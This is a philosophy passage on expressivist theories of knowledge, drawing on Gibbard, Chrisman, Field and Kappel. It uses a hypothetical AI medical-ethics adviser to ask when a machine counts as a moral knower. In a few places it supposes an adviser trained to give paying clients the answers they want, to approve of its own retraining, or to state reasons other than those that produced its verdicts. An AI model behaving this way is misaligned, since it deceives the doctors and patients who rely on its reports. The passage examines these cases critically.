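The new version is an improvement by the developer's standards, which are agreement with the panel and fewer complaints. It is also an improvement by its own standards, if a preference for some answers over others is enough to give it standards. Ana can accept both statements and still think the adviser has become worse. In accepting them, she is describing how the new version measures up to somebody's standards, much as a historian might say that an execution was lawful under Roman law without approving of it. When she says the new version is better,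 without adding "by the developer's standards", she endorses the change.

The same goes for "the adviser knows". When Ana says this, she voices confidence that can only concern changes she counts as improvements. She uses her standards to judge the adviser, but her claim is not about those standards, as a contextualist would say it is. Ben can use his own standards to reject her claim.

Ana might defer to the developer's standards if she knows that it consulted experienced physicians. She would do so because she thinks physicians are worth listening to on this subject, and she would stop if she learned that the developer had consulted only the hospital's lawyers.

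Ana has less reason to defer to the adviser's opinion of itself. A developer could train a system to approve of whatever its latest training had done to it. Each version would endorse the change that produced it, much like Henry, whose beliefs are secure because he rejects everything that might disturb them. But Ana can still assess the reasons the adviser gives. The adviser might point out that some competent patients ask not to hear bad news, and that her rule would force it on them. She may then find that her own respect for patients' wishes counts against the rule. If so, she would be using one of her own standards to revise another, at the suggestion of the system she was judging.

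Ana can still misapply her standards, for instance by mistaking a fluent answer for a sensitive one. The standards themselves may also be poor, and she can admit this. Blackburn's account was built to explain remarks like "I might be wrong about what makes a good judge." She also cannot turn the adviser into a knower by changing what she admires. Ridge notes that when people imagine having different standards, they assess that imagined self by the standards they actually have. If Ana imagines coming to admire flattery, she can say now that a flattering adviser still would not know anything about medical ethics, and that her future self would be wrong to say it did.

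Egan's guarantee would not protect Ana's claim about the adviser either. Even if expressivists have to accept it, the guarantee covers only judgments that would survive every improvement, and her claim depends on how the adviser works, which she knows only from tests. If further tests showed that it had learned to side against families in every case, she would withdraw the claim. She would say that she had been wrong and that the adviser had never known, not that it had stopped knowing when she read the results.

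## Gibbard: knowledge as a plan to rely on someone's judgment

Allan Gibbard holds that when we say someone knows something, we express a plan to rely on that person's judgment. Someone who thinks an adviser knows the answer, for example, will usually act on it without asking anyone else. Blackburn instead takes the speaker to be confident that the verdict will last. Gibbard set out his account in chapter 11 of *Thinking How to Live* (2003), as part of a theory that all talk of what people ought to do or believe expresses plans.

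### Planning for situations that may never arise

A contingency plan is a decision made in advance about what to do or believe if some situation arises. A hotel guest who reads the notice on the door and thinks "if there's a fire, take the stairs" has such a plan, even if there is never a fire.

Gibbard (2009), in *Evolving Moral Knowledge*, suggests as a first approximation that to believe "I must leave at noon" is to plan to leave at noon. This doesn't work for more complicated beliefs. A person who hasn't looked at the clock can believe "Either it's not yet noon or I must leave now" without planning to leave or to stay. Gibbard says this person has ruled out both thinking that noon has come and rejecting the plan to leave. People can negate beliefs understood this way and join them with "or" and "if", which gives Gibbard an answer to Geach, who had pointed out that a moral sentence can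 follow an "if" without expressing any attitude.

Gibbard uses "plan" in an unusual sense, in which a person can plan to do something without expecting to do it. He describes a man who goes on a ruinous drinking binge each Saturday and is sorry about it until the next one. The man knows he will drink again next Saturday, yet he plans to keep away from liquor. Gibbard thinks people have a mental system for working out what to do in situations they aren't in, and that it often controls what they do when the time comes, although appetite or dread can overwhelm it. So a person can plan to rely on a doctor's judgment and still be too frightened to phone for the test result.

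People can even plan for situations they could not possibly be in. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, says that belief in natural selection is warranted on our evidence but would not have been on David Hume's. Hume died in 1776, long before Darwin published. To think this is roughly to plan to believe in natural selection given our evidence and not to believe in it given Hume's, though nobody will ever have to carry out the second part of the plan.

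### Relying on Mary

On Gibbard's account, as Duval and Côté-Bouchard report it, someone who says "Mary knows that it is raining" expresses a plan to rely on Mary's judgment that it is raining when deciding what to do, such as whether to take an umbrella or bring in the washing. Duval and Côté-Bouchard class this as a pure theory because on this theory the claim expresses only the plan. They doubt that expressivists can explain what such plans motivate people to do.

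The plan explains why "knows" is factive. To rely on Mary's judgment that it is raining is to treat that judgment as true, and nobody can coherently do that while thinking it is dry.

In his lecture on moral knowledge, Gibbard suggests that knowledge is reliable belief, and that to call a belief reliable is to call it a "belief to rely on". People who ask what they know are then planning which ways of forming beliefs to rely on. This helps explain why people who already condemn slavery would not say that Carl knows it is wrong, since he came to believe it by tossing a coin. They could safely act on his opinion, but they would not plan to rely on opinions formed by tossing coins. The coin with "slavery is wrong" on both sides is no better to rely on. Gibbard remarks that a rumor is no indication of the truth if we would expect it to arise whether or not it was true. He has ordinary facts in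 mind, but someone undecided about slavery would dismiss the two-sided coin for much the same reason.

The plan can also cover people whom the speaker will never consult. Suppose a historian says that the captain of a ship lost in 1820 knew a storm was coming. It is too late for her to act on his judgment, but she can plan for the case of being the captain, with his barometer and his experience of those waters. Her plan for that case is to trust the judgment that a storm is coming and make for harbor. Gibbard applies this kind of planning to other people's beliefs and choices, and it can easily be extended to relying on what they know.

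A false belief can be well supported. A physicist in 1880 had excellent evidence that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, and anyone with only that evidence should have relied on it. But the physicist did not know this, because in Einstein's theory, as Gibbard presents it, mass increases with speed. A speaker who plans only for the case of having the physicist's evidence is calling the belief justified. To call it knowledge, the speaker must also use their own beliefs in making the plan. Gibbard has a device for this, which he designed for questions about meaning. He imagines that he is about to become Pierre, who speaks only French, and plans what to accept once he is Pierre, using facts about Pierre that Pierre may not know. Someone who was about to become the physicist, and who remembered Einstein's theory, would plan not to rely on the belief about mass.

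With this device alone, though, Carl would again count as knowing that slavery is wrong, since a speaker who remembers that it is wrong can safely rely on Carl's coin. The speaker must therefore share the verdict and also plan to rely on judgments formed in that way when they don't already have the answer. Blackburn's account needed the same two parts once we extended it to handle Carl's case.

People may also plan to rely on a judgment for bad reasons. An employee might base every decision on the boss's sales forecast because the boss fires anyone who doubts it, but he would not say that the boss knows what sales will be. Valencia Pacheco objects that Gibbard needs to distinguish good reasons for relying on a judgment from bad ones. The obvious way is to ask whether relying on it is a means to the truth, but this brings back the link between judgment and truth that expressivists had hoped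 to avoid explaining.

Gibbard could answer part of this. The employee relies on the forecast in what he does but not in what he thinks, and if he could bet anonymously, he might bet against it. The relevant plan is to let the judgment settle the question in one's own mind. Some people will make such plans for poor reasons. A patient who accepts a cheerful prognosis because it comforts her may say that her doctor knows she will recover. She has expressed a plan to rely on the doctor, and anyone who disagrees is rejecting that plan. But this doesn't answer Valencia Pacheco's question of why comfort is the wrong kind of reason, and Gibbard can hardly answer it without saying something about truth. He can use the word "true", since on his view thinking a judgment true is agreeing with it, but it is unclear whether so thin a notion of truth can answer her question.

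### Before the answer is in

A plan to rely on Mary is most useful to a speaker who has no verdict yet. Someone packing in a windowless room might say that Mary, who has just come in from the street, knows whether it is raining. They plan to take an umbrella if Mary thinks it is raining and leave it behind if she thinks it isn't. In Gibbard's terms, they rule out Mary judging that it is raining while they reject this, and Mary judging that it is dry while they reject that. They can do this without leaning either way, just as the person who hasn't looked at the clock can.

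Similarly, a doctor who can't decide whether to hide a diagnosis might say that her adviser knows whether hiding it is permissible. She plans to regard hiding it as wrong if the adviser judges it wrong, and as permissible if the adviser judges it permissible. Blackburn's account had trouble with "knows whether" because the speaker had no verdict to be confident in, but on Gibbard's account the speaker needs only a plan for each answer.

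The speaker must also think that Mary has an opinion about the weather. If she came in through an underground garage and never looked outside, she does not know whether it is raining. The thought that she has an opinion looks like an ordinary belief about Mary, which gives some reason to doubt that the claim expresses only a plan.

A plan made before the answer is in may not survive the answer. Suppose that the doctor leans toward thinking it wrong to hide the diagnosis, and the adviser judges that she may. She has ruled out rejecting its verdict while crediting it with knowledge, but she can restore consistency either by accepting the verdict or by withdrawing the credit. Which she should do depends on how sure she was. Say she thinks that the adviser gets nine in ten questions of this kind right, whichever answer is correct, and that it reaches its answers independently of her. If moral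 confidence works like ordinary confidence, and p is how confident she was that hiding the diagnosis is wrong, her confidence after hearing the answer should be

0.1p ÷ (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)).

If the doctor was 60 percent sure of her opinion, she should now be 14 percent sure and follow the adviser. If she was 95 percent sure, she should still be 68 percent sure and conclude that the adviser is probably wrong. She should be evenly split if she was 90 percent sure, which is the adviser's success rate in these invented figures. So even a doctor who plans to rely on the adviser need not follow it on questions where she is surer of her own opinion than of the adviser.

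### Answers nobody has heard

To call the adviser a moral knower is to plan to rely on its answers to questions nobody has asked it yet. Agreeing with its answers doesn't require such a plan. Suppose Dan has read 50 of them and agrees with every one, but he worked out each question for himself first and intends to do the same with the next. Dan agrees with the adviser without relying on it, and he might agree just as often with a newspaper columnist who happens to share his opinions. Ana does rely on the adviser, because she would accept the fifty-first answer before working out the question herself.

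If Ana plans to accept the adviser's answers only when they match her own, she is not planning to rely on it. To credit it with any knowledge, she must be willing to accept some answer from it that she would not have accepted otherwise. She can still plan to stop and think if an answer seems monstrous, and rely on the adviser in the many cases where she would have been unsure.

Ana can also expect some of the adviser's answers to be wrong. If each of 20 answers independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. So she can plan to rely on each answer as it comes while expecting at least one to mislead her. Calling the adviser a moral knower is therefore weaker in one respect than claiming, for each of the 20 questions, that it knows the answer, because those 20 claims together would commit her to its getting every one right.

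Her plan can leave out whole subjects. Gibbard's teacher Richard Brandt studied the ethical thinking of some Hopi in the late 1940s. Young Hopi men had played a game in which they buried a chicken up to its neck and tried to pull it out by the neck while riding past. The people Brandt asked saw nothing wrong with this, although they believed a chicken feels pain as people do. Gibbard says the real facts were more complex, and treats "Brandt's Hopi" as hypothetical people who fit this description. He thinks the chicken's pain is a weighty reason against the game, even for them. On his account, thinking this means planning to give weight to the pain in the hypothetical case of being one of them. He would no longer treat them as fellow inquirers into whether animal pain matters, but he would gladly think through other questions with them.

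Gibbard admits that he can't fault these people as judges without assuming that he is right about the chicken. This is awkward for him because he also says that if two well-credentialed doctors regard each other as fools and would give a patient different advice, the patient has no reason to believe whichever one he happens to see. Ana would be in the patient's position if the original adviser and the retrained one disagreed on a question she had no view on, and she had no reason to prefer either of them. Gibbard thinks that his own position is different because he is planning how to weigh animal pain, and people can only plan by their own judgment. In his planning, he gives more weight to what pain is like than to the worry that he would plan differently if he were one of Brandt's Hopi. He often trusts other people's judgment too, but says he uses his own to decide that they are trustworthy.

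This reply depends on his expressivism. Gibbard says that if moral facts were like the shapes of everyday objects, we would need to explain how we became able to judge them correctly. Sharon Street has argued that if moral facts are independent of our minds, there is no reason to think natural selection would have made us good at judging them. Gibbard does not think moral judgments have to pass the tests we set for judgments of shape. He still has standards for them, and would not trust his own ethical judgment on a question if he thought contemplating the facts vividly and repeatedly would change his mind.

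On this view, Ana has to decide, by her own standards, whether to rely on judgments reached the way the adviser reaches them. She does not have to show that the adviser detects moral facts, which she could not show about her friends either. This demand may seem too easy to meet, since a person with terrible standards can call a terrible adviser a moral knower. Gibbard would agree that people can make such a claim, but he would reject the claim itself.

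### A thermometer and a liar

People rely on thermometers more readily than on most other people, but they don't seriously say that a thermometer knows the temperature. If a knowledge claim only expressed a plan to rely on something, it would be hard to see why they don't say this.

Gibbard's best reply is that the plan is to rely on a judgment, and a thermometer leaves the judging to its user. If it hangs in direct sun and shows 40 degrees, the user has to notice the sun and discount the reading. If we ask Mary how warm it is, she can allow for the sun herself, and relying on her judgment includes leaving that to her.

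A descriptivist will say that the reply appeals to a plain fact, that thermometers have no beliefs, but Gibbard might not agree that this fact is plain. He proposes that questions about what someone means or thinks are questions about which sentences to accept in that person's place, given their evidence and dispositions. I can plan which sentences to accept in Pierre's place, but I can't do this for a thermometer, which has no sentences to accept or reject. The adviser is a harder case because it produces sentences and may change its answer when a user tells it more about the patient's wishes. But if its users have to correct for its habits, for instance by ignoring it whenever a family is involved, they are treating it much as they would treat a thermometer in the sun.

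A liar presents the opposite problem, because people credit him with knowledge but don't rely on what he says. Suppose an art dealer tells a customer that a forged painting is genuine. When she finds out, she says he knew all along that it was forged. She plans to rely on his judgment, which his sales talk concealed. If she could read his diary, or see which paintings he bought for himself, she would be guided by that. The same is true of a hospital ethicist who thinks it wrong to hide a diagnosis but, for a fee, tells families it is fine. He has moral knowledge, and most people would blame him more because of it. He makes a poor informant, which raises a different problem for Edward Craig, whose theory of knowledge starts from people's need for good informants.

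Reliable statements can likewise come from someone without sound judgment. For example, when a press officer reads out an expert panel's statement about a vaccine, reporters can rely on the statement without thinking that she knows any of it, and she may not even believe it.

A remark can be useful even if it is neither sincere nor well informed. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, imagine two colleagues, Sonja and Rahij. Whenever they meet, one jokes that the other's new paper has messed up the statistics. One day Rahij makes the joke, and Sonja thinks back to her draft and realizes she did make a mistake. She has learned something from Rahij without relying on his judgment or word. Landes and colleagues think an AI system could show people moral truths in this way, whether or not it believes what it says.

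### Taking moral views on trust

Landes and colleagues call what happened to Sonja inspiration, and contrast it with deference, in which a person believes something on someone else's authority. Deference is often harmless or necessary, since most people who know why the sky is blue have not checked the physics, but many philosophers think there is something wrong with it in ethics. Alison Hills, for example, accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from others, but argues that they should aim for moral understanding, which includes the ability to work out for themselves why an act is wrong. Landes and colleagues worry that people who follow an artificial adviser without understanding its reasons will lose their moral skills, as people who always use GPS lose their ability to find their way. They might act well while they had the adviser, but they would be no better at judging without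 it.

Suppose Ruth says that her grandmother knows whether it is wrong to move an elderly relative into a home against his will, but that it would be wrong to adopt her grandmother's view on trust. Ruth seems consistent. But if her first remark expresses a plan to rely on her grandmother's judgment, her second seems to withdraw that plan.

Gibbard can first point out that plans can be conditional. Ruth can plan to think the question through if she has time, and to follow her grandmother if the hospital phones at three in the morning and needs a decision. Even if she would refuse to defer then, she can still plan to act on the judgment in the hypothetical case where she is her grandmother, with long experience of families and old age. That plan doesn't require her to take anything on trust now.

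Ruth also faces a difficulty that arises on any account of knowledge, descriptivist or expressivist. If her grandmother knows whether the move is wrong, and judges that it is, then it is wrong. So once Ruth learns her grandmother's verdict, she can't keep saying that her grandmother knows and still have no view of her own. She must either accept the verdict or stop saying that her grandmother knows.

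She can consistently object to accepting the verdict without trying to understand the reasons for it. A student who copies the answer 12 from the back of a textbook can be sure that it is right, but he has not learned to solve the equation. Ruth may think that she owes it to her relative to understand why the move would be wrong, and that she should not lecture her brother about it until she does. She can plan to rely on her grandmother for the verdict and on her own thinking for the reasons. This seems to be Gibbard's best reply to Hills, and it removes most of the objection's force, because Hills does not deny that testimony can provide moral knowledge.

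It does not help with every critic. Someone might credit the grandmother with moral knowledge yet plan never to rely on her judgment in any situation, real or imagined. A descriptivist can say that this person has recognized a fact and chosen to ignore it. Gibbard has to say that they have not really credited her with knowledge, which may seem stubborn if they insist that they have. But most people who talk this way probably have a narrower plan in mind. Someone who says "The machine may know more about ethics than I do, but nobody should ever listen to it" may worry about what would happen to people who got used to listening. They could still plan to rely on its judgment for an imagined case in which this would do no harm.

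### Judgment, statements and use

Suppose Ana has called the adviser a moral knower, and the hospital asks her whether to install it on every ward. On Gibbard's account, she can still advise against it, because she has endorsed its judgment on questions of medical ethics but not its statements or its use. Its statements are worth relying on only if they report its judgment. If the developer has trained it to give paying clients the answers they want, it is in the same position as the ethicist who takes a fee. Ana might also worry that young doctors who consult it will never learn to think through a hard case, or that patients will have nobody to complain to when it is wrong.

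Ben might advise the hospital to install a Socratic version of the adviser, the kind Landes and colleagues favor, which questions its users instead of telling them what to do. He does not think that the adviser knows anything about medical ethics, but a doctor can learn from a good question without trusting whoever asked it.

The adviser's judgment is harder to separate from its statements than the art dealer's, because the dealer has a diary and hangs paintings in his own house. Ana could compare what the adviser tells a paying client with what it says without the client's instructions. She could also give it a task that requires acting on a verdict, such as drafting a letter to the patient, and see whether it does what it told the client was right. If its answers agree across these settings, she has some reason to treat them as its judgment. If they change with every audience, she has no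 reason to pick out one set as what it really thinks, and it has no judgment for her to rely on. She could still consult it as she would a thermometer, discounting each answer according to who was asking.

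## Chrisman, Field and Kappel: knowledge and the norms a speaker accepts

A pharmacist reads the label on a bottle once and is right about what is inside. One colleague says the pharmacist knows what is inside, while another says she won't know until she has read the label twice. The colleagues seem to be applying different standards. Matthew Chrisman, Hartry Field and Klemens Kappel have each tried to explain judgments like these by the standards, or norms, that the speaker accepts. Chrisman developed his account in 2007 to improve on contextualism.

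### Nora and the pharmacy

Contextualists think that "knows" shifts with the speaker's context, much as "I'm hungry" is about Leah when Leah says it and about Tom when Tom does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007), they typically hold that the standard for "knows" rises when the speaker has more at stake or takes skeptical doubts seriously.

Suppose Nora wants cough drops on a Sunday. She says her brother knows the pharmacy is open, because it was open when he went there last Sunday. An hour later she hears that her father has run out of insulin, and she says her brother doesn't know it is open, though his evidence hasn't changed. A contextualist can say both remarks are true, since Nora first said that he met a low standard and then that he failed to meet a high one.

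Contextualists also use the shifting standard to answer a skeptical argument:

- I don't know that I am not a brain in a vat, with somebody feeding me all my experiences.
- If I don't know that, I don't know that I have hands.
- So I don't know that I have hands.

Contextualists say that thinking about the possibility that I am a brain in a vat raises the standard for knowledge. The skeptic's conclusion that I don't know I have hands is then true, but it means only that I fail an extraordinary standard. In ordinary conversation, I can still truly say that I know I have hands. David Lewis proposed that people know something if their evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those that we are properly ignoring. Once somebody mentions the vat, we are no longer ignoring it.

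Chrisman argued that expressivists can keep these advantages and avoid two objections, one of which he calls the "dialectical intuitions problem". *Not Expressivist Enough* lists the three kinds of case it covers: retraction, reaffirmation and disagreement. If someone reminds Nora of her first remark, she will probably retract it and say that she was wrong. On the contextualist view she has nothing to retract, just as someone who said "it's raining" in Leeds has nothing to take back on reaching York in sunshine. When the insulin has arrived, she may reaffirm that her brother knew all along and treat her denial as the mistake. People with different standards, like Ana and Ben, argue as if only one of them could be right.

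The other objection is to the usual contextualist reply that speakers don't notice the shift. Stewart Cohen, a contextualist, accepts that competent speakers mistake compatible knowledge claims for conflicting ones. But people never make this kind of mistake with "I" or "here", so it would be odd if they made it with a verb as common as "know". McKenna argues that contextualists can answer the linguistic evidence against them, so the objections may not refute contextualism.

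Chrisman proposes that someone who says "S knows that p" believes that norms *e* entitle S to a true belief that p, and also expresses acceptance of those norms. A contextualist can agree with the claim about belief, since on both views the norms may vary from speaker to speaker. But on Chrisman's view, Nora has stopped accepting the lax norms she accepted earlier. She takes back her first remark much as a new vegetarian might say that it was wrong to eat last month's steak, even though she saw nothing wrong with it then. She has not misunderstood the word "knows", because her earlier attitude conflicts with her present one.

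Chrisman offered this account only provisionally. In *From Epistemic Expressivism to Epistemic Inferentialism* (2010), he suspects that knowledge claims are not practical in the way moral claims are. Saying that Plato didn't know things about Google, for example, doesn't seem to move anyone to do anything. He turns instead to the role of knowledge claims in inference.

The 2007 account describes a speaker as accepting norms, but it also leaves open whether some norms are better than others and what would make them so. Field says more about this.

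### No fluid to measure

In *Epistemology without metaphysics* (2009), Field rejects the idea that a belief contains a certain quantity of justification, which he mockingly calls "justificatory fluid". Epistemologists often argue as if this quantity existed and their job were to measure it. Field also rejects what he calls the dipstick model, which adds that there is a single correct standard, or at least a most privileged one, for how much fluid a belief needs.

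Field does think there are facts about methods of forming beliefs. Some methods are more reliable than others, and some are more powerful, meaning roughly that they answer more questions. Carter and Chrisman explain that Field sees these two features as competing and thinks no fact settles how to weigh them.

Suppose that two doctors each see 100 patients with a rash. The cautious doctor names a disease only when a laboratory test confirms it. She diagnoses 40 patients and is right about 39. The bold doctor goes by the look of the rash, diagnoses all 100, and is right about 80. The cautious doctor is more reliable and the bold one more powerful. If a right diagnosis counts as 1 and a wrong one as −c, their scores are

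cautious: 39 − c

bold: 80 − 20c.

The scores are equal when c is 41/19, or about 2.2. Someone who thinks a wrong diagnosis is three times as bad as a right one is good will prefer the cautious method, and someone who thinks the two matter equally will prefer the bold one. Counting more diagnoses would improve the estimates of how often each doctor is right, but it would not determine what c should be.

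On Field's view, someone who calls the bold doctor's beliefs justified takes a stand on such questions. Field wrote in 1996 that justification is "a matter of policy rather than fact", and that the question is whether the policy is good. According to Grajner's *Hybrid expressivism and epistemic justification* (2014), Field's account in a 1998 paper also includes an ordinary belief that the person meets the norms the speaker favors. Field now calls his view evaluativism.

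Field compares claims about justification with claims about simultaneity. In Einstein's theory, two events can be simultaneous relative to one frame of reference and not relative to another, and neither frame is the correct one. Newton talked about simultaneity without knowing this. In the same way, a belief can be justified relative to one set of norms and not relative to another. But people with different norms often have something to argue about, whereas two physicists who use different frames do not. Field sees a milder case of such disagreement in the word "rich". Someone who scoffs at the idea that $5 million makes a person rich, and says that $100 million does, is rejecting the other person's cutoff as well as reporting a different one.

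### Why some norms are still better

Field agrees that no norm is more correct than another, because he doesn't think norms can be correct in the realist's sense. It doesn't follow that all norms are equally good, or that a person who forms beliefs by reading horoscopes is doing as well as anyone else. Some bread recipes are better than others, though no recipe is true. Paul Boghossian once wrote that on such views nothing "epistemically privileges" one set of principles over another, but he later told Field that the remark was careless.

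Field thinks norms are better or worse relative to goals. If we want to know whether it will rain, a norm of trusting barometers is better than a norm of trusting horoscopes. A person who reads horoscopes for comfort may have a different goal, and Field can't accuse them of overlooking a fact about which goal is right. He can still think comfort is a bad goal for someone deciding whether to sail.

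Field also doubts that there is a best set of norms. Some sets may be impossible to rank against each other, but that doesn't make them equally good. Suppose I can't say whether the cautious doctor's method is better than the bold one's. The bold doctor then buys a brighter lamp and gets 81 diagnoses right instead of 80. His new method is clearly better than his old one, but I may still be unable to rank it against the cautious doctor's. If being unable to rank two methods meant they were equally good, his old and new methods would both be as good as the cautious doctor's, and so as good as each other, even though the new one is better.

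We also need norms to collect the evidence we use to judge norms. For example, a doctor who trusts her first impressions might keep a record of them, compare it with later test results, and find that she is often wrong about children. If she then starts using a checklist for children, she has revised one norm by relying on others, such as trusting the laboratory and her own notes. Blackburn's sailors repair their boat in the same way. Field thinks even our most basic methods are open to revision.

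His later paper *Epistemology from an Evaluativist Perspective* (2018) argues that this affects how epistemologists should work, in particular how they should answer some skeptics, although expressivists often say that their theories leave such matters unchanged. If there are no facts about which norms are correct, a skeptic can't unsettle us by asking how we know that we have found the correct ones. The skeptic can only ask whether other norms would serve us better, and we can investigate that.

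All this is mainly about justification, but Field says in a footnote that he is inclined to treat knowledge in a similar way, because he thinks it is a normative notion and that an account purely in terms of reliability is inadequate. One approach he mentions takes knowledge to be undefeated justification of a high enough degree. He reads contextualists and Chrisman as letting norms determine how much justification knowledge requires, whereas he lets them determine what counts as justification. He admits that knowledge would need a separate discussion if it doesn't require justification at all.

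### When to stop checking

Kappel objects that Field and Chrisman both treat a knowledge claim as a claim about justification with truth added. Suppose a doctor concludes from a good X-ray that a patient's wrist is broken. A colleague has already seen a second, clearer scan, which confirms it. The colleague can think that the doctor is right and has good reason for her opinion, but should still wait for the second scan before operating. He could say all this without saying that she knows the wrist is broken. If he said that she knows, he would seem to be telling her that she doesn't need to wait.

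More justification doesn't always make us more willing to call a belief knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets has overwhelming reason to think it will lose, but most people wouldn't say they know it will. They would say they know it lost after reading the winning number in a newspaper, although newspapers probably misprint more than one number in a million. Kappel suspects that some merely justified beliefs have more justification than some beliefs that count as knowledge, and that we still treat the two kinds differently.

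He describes this different treatment with two sets of norms, the k-norms for known beliefs and the j-norms for beliefs that are justified but not known. Both apply to S, the person who believes that p.

| | If S knows that p (k-norms) | If S is only justified in believing that p (j-norms) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | S should regard p as true and exempt it from doubt. | S should, depending on the circumstances, consider that p may be false. |
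| Inquiry | S should not look for further evidence for or against p. | S should be open to the need for more inquiry. |
| Action | S should act on p and disregard the chance that it is false, for instance by refusing to bet against it. | S may reasonably act on p, with the chance of error in mind where it matters. |

On Kappel's account, someone who says "S knows that p" endorses the k-norms for S's belief, as held in S's epistemic position. The speaker thinks that position is good enough for S to stop inquiring. Kappel develops the account without claiming it is correct, and critics dispute whether judging that someone knows moves people to end an inquiry.

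Kappel explains why "she knows" is a compliment, even though endorsing norms for someone is not always one. A person who thinks a murderer should go to prison, for example, also endorses a norm. Suppose a traveler half remembers that her plane leaves at two. Her booking confirms this, but then she wonders whether the ticket has a misprint, and she could keep raising such doubts all morning. Once she is in a good enough position to judge, she is better off treating the question as closed, because she no longer has to keep checking or plan for unlikely errors.

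Chrisman told Kappel that their views might be the same. If being "entitled" to a belief includes being allowed to stop inquiring, then Chrisman's formula already contains the k-norms. Kappel did not object. Still, the norms Chrisman calls *e* vary from speaker to speaker, unlike the k-norms. In ethics, Kappel says, two people who accept incompatible norms can both be making moral judgments, for instance about whether it is wrong for same-sex couples to raise children. But someone who thought that known beliefs should remain under suspicion would not be talking about knowledge. People who disagree about whether S knows normally agree on what S may do if S knows, and disagree on whether S's position is good enough.

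The accounts fit together quite well if Chrisman and Field are describing what a belief must do to qualify as knowledge, and Kappel is describing what follows once it qualifies. Similarly, people can disagree about how hard a driving test should be while agreeing that anyone who passes may drive alone.

### A method that is right 85 percent of the time

In an example he calls overly crude, Kappel supposes that S has a true belief that p, reached by a method that is right 85 percent of the time in certain circumstances. S is in those circumstances and believes it is proper to rely on the method. Someone else, A, says on this basis that S knows that p. Kappel holds that A has endorsed the k-norms for S's belief, which is more than reporting these facts but is not reporting a further fact.

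The figure leaves open whether the traveler should look up a departure time. Suppose her memory is right in 85 percent of cases, and looking up a time takes five minutes and always catches an error. If she is catching a bus and a mistake would delay her by 20 minutes, she loses 0.15 × 20, or 3 minutes, on average by not looking. That is less than the five minutes looking would take, so she should go. If a mistake would make her miss a plane and lose a whole day, she loses 0.15 × 1,440, or 216 minutes, on average by not looking. She should then look up the time, even though her memory is as good as before.

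A descriptivist can accept this. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that what is at stake for S affects whether S knows, but that this is still a matter of fact. They could say that the traveler knows when the bus leaves and doesn't know when the plane does. So the example shows that the 85 percent alone doesn't settle whether S knows, but it leaves open whether a larger set of facts would.

The k-norm about betting somewhat strengthens Kappel's case. Suppose someone offers S a bet that wins $10 if p is false and loses $1 if p is true. Going by the 85 percent alone, S should expect to gain 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 1, or 65 cents, but under the k-norms S should refuse. A more reliable method doesn't remove the conflict. At 99 percent, a bet that wins $200 or loses $1 has an expected gain of about a dollar, and at any figure below 100 percent, some bet against p has a positive expected gain. So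 someone who endorses the k-norms thinks S should stop calculating with the figure, which goes beyond noting that it is high.

This also makes the k-norms look too strict. Most people who say they know when the bus leaves would hesitate if a stranger offered them $1,000 against $1. They might then check the timetable and say they weren't sure after all. Kappel could answer that the k-norms are worth following because we rarely get such offers, and that someone who starts weighing one has stopped treating the belief as known. That seems right about how people behave, but it means a generous enough offer can make a knowledge claim lapse.

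A knowledge claim may seem to do nothing if it doesn't report a further fact. Mark Kaplan argued in 1985 that someone who has weighed the evidence and concluded that p has nothing left to find out by asking "But do I know that p?" He called the distinction between what we know and what we don't a fifth wheel in inquiry, at least if knowledge is justified true belief. Kappel agrees that there is nothing more to find out. He compares the question with a painter's decision that a picture is finished. The painter has decided to stop adding to the picture and is ready to exhibit or sell it, but she hasn't discovered anything new in it.

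### Ana and Ben argue about norms

Ana and Ben still agree on the verdict and on the test results. Suppose Ana's norms entitle a judge to a verdict if it usually gets such questions right and changes its answer when the case changes in a relevant way. Ben's norms also require the judge to be able to give the reasons that actually led to the verdict. Both agree that the adviser meets Ana's norms but fails Ben's, because the reasons it gives are often not the ones that produced its answer. On Chrisman's account, they share these beliefs but disagree about which norms to accept.

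Field's account gives them more to discuss. Ben wants something that the score doesn't measure, whereas asking for 99 matches instead of 90 would only be asking for more of what Ana values. Ana can ask what his requirement is for. If he says that systems which report their real reasons make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar cases, they can test that on several systems. If the tests show no difference, he may drop the requirement. Or he may say that he also wants doctors to be able to challenge the advice, and that they can't do this without the real reasons. Ana would then have to argue about whether that goal matters for knowledge, which no test of the adviser would settle. She might point out that human ethicists often misreport their reasons too, and ask whether Ben is willing to say that they know nothing.

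On Kappel's account, the dispute is closer to what happens on the ward. Suppose Ana leaves a note for Priya, the night doctor, who has to answer the family. If Ana writes "The adviser thinks you can't hide it, and it's usually right", Priya has some reason to follow the advice and some reason to phone the ethics committee first. If Ana writes "The adviser knows you can't hide it", she has told Priya that the question is closed. Ana could hardly add "but check, in case it's wrong", though she could add "but phone the committee, because the hospital requires it", since that doesn't express doubt about the answer.

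Ben would happily leave the first note but would refuse to leave the second. On this account, they disagree about whether to leave the second note, which explains how they can agree on the 90 percent and still have a practical dispute.

### Who should stop when the knower is a machine

The k-norms apply to S, here the adviser. Read literally, Ana's claim means the adviser should treat its verdict as true, stop looking for evidence against it, and rely on it when drafting a letter to the patient. It is not obvious that a machine can be subject to norms like these. When we say a clock should strike at noon, we mean only that it is broken if it doesn't.

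Field gives a rough, two-part test for when a person follows a rule. The first part is that their behavior mostly accords with the rule and would still do so in a decent range of other circumstances. The second is that they tend to approve of behavior that accords with the rule and disapprove of behavior that violates it. A clock fails the second part because it doesn't approve or disapprove of anything. The adviser might pass both, since it could stop searching once it has settled a question, do the same in new cases, and mark down drafts that reopen the question for no reason. If so, it would follow the k-norms in Field's sense, whether or not it felt bound by them.

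Even then, Kappel's reason for valuing the k-norms doesn't easily apply to the adviser. A person who stops checking saves time and worry. The adviser might be able to recheck its answer in two seconds using almost no resources, and it is unclear whether anything can make it better or worse off. If anyone benefits from closing the question, it is probably Priya, who has a family waiting.

The hospital might also limit the adviser to ten seconds per question to save money. The manager who set the limit would want the adviser to stop inquiring, but would not be saying that it knows the answers. On Kappel's account, the manager would be attributing knowledge only if they thought the adviser could stop because its position was good enough.

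Saying that the k-norms bind the users instead would not fit many cases of human knowledge. A detective may say that the murderer knows who did it, and the detective still has to investigate, although the murderer has no need to. Other people gain a knower's right to stop checking only if they learn the answer from a source good enough for them to stop too.

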